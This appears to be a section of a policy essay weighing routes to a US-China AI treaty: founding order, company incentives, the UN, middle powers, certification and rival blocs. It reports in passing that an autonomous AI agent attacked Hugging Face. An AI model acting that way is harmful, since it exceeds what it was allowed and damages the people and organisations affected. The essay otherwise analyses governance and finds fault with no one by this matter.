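*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) provides the best theoretical support for starting small. It explains why the founders of an international organisation might admit members one after another, in an order that depends on what each wants. For example, five states might want limits of strictness 10, 9, 6, 4 and 2. If all five set the limit by majority vote, it will be 6, the middle state's preference. If the two strictest states instead set a limit of 9 and admit only states that accept it,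 the treaty will be stricter, provided that membership is worth having and newcomers cannot vote to loosen the rules.

The founders in such a scheme should be the states that most want strict rules. The United States and China would found a two-party AI framework because they build the most dangerous systems, but the American government currently wants fewer rules than many of its allies. A treaty they wrote first might set a weak limit that later members could not strengthen. Judging by their public statements, France and Britain would be keener founders, but a strict treaty between them would cover almost no frontier AI. No order of joining can by itself solve the problem that the governments most willing to restrain AI are not the ones most able to do so.

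### Companies and the states left out

Private companies make most of the decisions that a treaty would govern. Chatham House notes that regulators mostly cannot test frontier models and rely on what developers choose to tell them. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI safety institute, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Two governments that signed a treaty could therefore be making promises about their own companies that they could not check.

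The companies are also divided about what they want. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council in September that his company did not feel locked into a race, had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week after they first called for a slower pace. A company that slows down while its rivals carry on loses customers and investors, so its promise to slow down is least reliable when competition is strongest. Roytburg adds that a few well-funded companies could most easily afford extensive testing and verification, which gives the leading laboratories a commercial reason to support rules and smaller ones a reason to object.

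This weakens the claim that only two parties need to be convinced, but it doesn't make a two-party treaty worse than a wider one, since a treaty among fifty states would have to govern the same laboratories. The companies' support might help, because a president who could say that the leading American laboratories wanted a limit would have an easier time with Congress.

States outside the deal could refuse to accept it. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned at the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Such a government could see a US-China limit on advanced AI as an agreement between the technology's two richest owners to keep everyone else out. Oye describes a similar effect in the trade blocs of the 1930s. Arrangements among a few countries harmed outsiders, some of which then tried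 to undermine the arrangements, while others pressed for a wider opening of trade.

Outsiders would still gain from a lower risk of disaster, and they could also receive something more tangible, as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty received help with nuclear power. Cheap computing time in monitored data centres would be a fair equivalent. Most states have no prospect of training a frontier model, so they would lose little from a limit that left ordinary uses alone. But the two powers would have to make this offer at the start, because a promise of future benefits would not persuade governments that had just watched Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models.

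### The UN route

France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a high-level meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, the day before Xi went to the White House. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises the invited speakers' proposals. Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for a way to evaluate frontier models and verify commitments, common tests for loss of control and misuse, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. Altman asked for shared standards for measuring what models can do, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels that include operators of critical infrastructure as well as governments.

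These proposals also start small, but with modest promises from many countries, whereas a two-party framework would start with a demanding promise from two. A ban on AI-made germ weapons would require almost no new concessions from governments, since the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids the weapons, and it would do little directly about loss of control. The incident system would be more useful, and in one respect better than a line between Washington and Beijing, because Australia or any other affected country could be part of it. After an autonomous AI agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, Clément Delangue, who runs the company, proposed a stricter system that would oblige companies to share the full record of what their agents had done.

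The governments' replies were less encouraging. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's delegate also wanted human control of AI but said that each state should decide on the controls for itself. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal weight on development and security, but the report mentions no specific proposal from him.

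The United States, China and Russia each have a veto in the Security Council, so binding action there would require Russian consent as well as the US-China agreement that a two-party framework aims at. The UN General Assembly has no vetoes but cannot bind anyone. Chatham House says that bargaining by consensus at the UN tends towards the lowest common denominator. The bilateral route also fits the American position better, since Trump objects to global rules but his officials proposed the incident channel with China.

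The UN could still help with the disagreement about p. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments discuss that evidence. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, telling the Council that "The dangers are real and imminent." He also asked for a common definition of an AI incident, and the US-China channel has no such definition. If the panel persuaded both governments that p was well above 5 per cent, it would do more for a treaty than more general promises would. But American officials who reject global governance may not listen to a UN panel. The panel also has no power to inspect laboratories, so it depends on what companies and governments disclose.

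Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" but had not been "kicked out of the car yet". His assessment seems about right, because the UN is a poor place to negotiate limits on American and Chinese laboratories but a reasonable place to collect evidence, define terms and bring in other states later.

### Pressure from middle powers

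Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said it would make control of AI central to the group's discussions and seek a single set of global standards. The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea and India. Another advantage is that no member has a formal veto, although the group normally works by consensus. It has no inspectors, and its statements are not binding.

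A few middle powers that supply chips, memory and lithography machines could in principle solve the problem that the two great powers cannot, by refusing to sell to any country whose laboratories race. If this lowered a racing government's score in the game above by more than 2 points, restraint would score higher than racing whatever the rival did, even with no risk of catastrophe.

They are very unlikely to try. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all belong to Pax Silica, and Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. Their companies would also lose their largest customers. Chatham House finds that middle powers are anxious about their own access to frontier technology and have become less willing to regulate it strictly. It also describes the EU as shifting its focus from safety to competitiveness. Middle powers may be more effective if they supply ideas and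 inspectors, or ask both leaders for the same modest concession, such as a place on the incident channel.

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) suggests a route that relies on market access. The two governments would begin by sharing information about risks and testing methods, without expecting any agreement. Later, a neutral technical body would write standards covering cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and independent auditors would certify models against them. The United States could require cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to check that a foreign open model had passed before hosting it. China could adopt a similar system or use the American one.

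MacCarthy thinks both countries have a commercial reason to agree, because otherwise each would ban the other's models. Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, so an American ban would hurt American companies. Any third country could adopt the same certificate without joining a treaty. But certification happens before release, so a laboratory that kept a dangerous model to itself would never need a certificate and could still lose control of the model.

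### Whether two organised blocs would help

Rival coalitions could supply the discipline that a two-party framework needs, since the two leaders would settle the terms and each would be responsible for its own side. The membership lists of Pax Silica and WAICO name 58 states between them, not counting WAICO's 38th member, which China has not publicly named. If all 58 bargained with one another, there would be 1,653 pairs. If the United States dealt with its 21 listed partners, China with its 36, and the two leaders with each other, there would be 58 relationships, including two for Kazakhstan, which is on both lists.

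CoCom, a committee run by the NATO countries and Japan during the Cold War, is an example of such discipline. It drew up a list of technologies its members would not sell to the Soviet Union. Oye explains that the list made cheating easier to recognise, because everyone knew which sales broke the rules. An American-led and a Chinese-led group could each list what their members must not supply to an undeclared data centre, and the two leaders could compare lists.

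A treaty negotiated between two coalition leaders would work only if China could make commitments on behalf of its partners, and WAICO gives it no authority to do so. Neither China nor the United States has any control over the roughly 135 UN members that belong to neither group. If China promised that no partner would host a forbidden training run, and Malaysia then hosted one, the United States would have to guess whether China had been deceived or had arranged it. Making a promise it couldn't keep would be worse for China than making none, because the United States would also lose confidence in the promises China could keep.

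To get that authority, Beijing would have to make membership exclusive, reward loyalty with scarce chips and defend its members against American penalties. Washington would respond in kind, as its draft letter to partners suggests. Each government would then care more about its rank and less about its own score. In the game, this raises the level of shared danger needed before restraint makes sense. A leader that had told its members the other side threatened them would also be embarrassed to sign a treaty with that side. Blocs can also turn small disputes into large ones. Oye notes that in 1914, retaliating against one member of an alliance amounted to retaliating against them all. An accident at a data centre in the Gulf could similarly become a quarrel between Washington and Beijing.

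The United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements while leading opposing blocs, so such rivalry does not rule out a treaty. But by then each had an arsenal the other feared, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both. Building AI blocs and hoping that a similar scare will follow without lasting damage would be a very risky way to prepare for negotiations.

The two powers also need governments with large data centres only to declare those centres, admit inspectors and refuse forbidden training runs, which is much less than loyalty. As long as nearly all advanced chips come from a few companies, suppliers can write these conditions into sales contracts, and Malaysia could accept them from both sides without joining either. If China learned to make advanced chips in large numbers, perhaps in the 2030s, a Chinese-led group would have its own supply and American contracts could not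 bind its members. A treaty would then depend on whether Beijing was willing and able to hold them to the same conditions.
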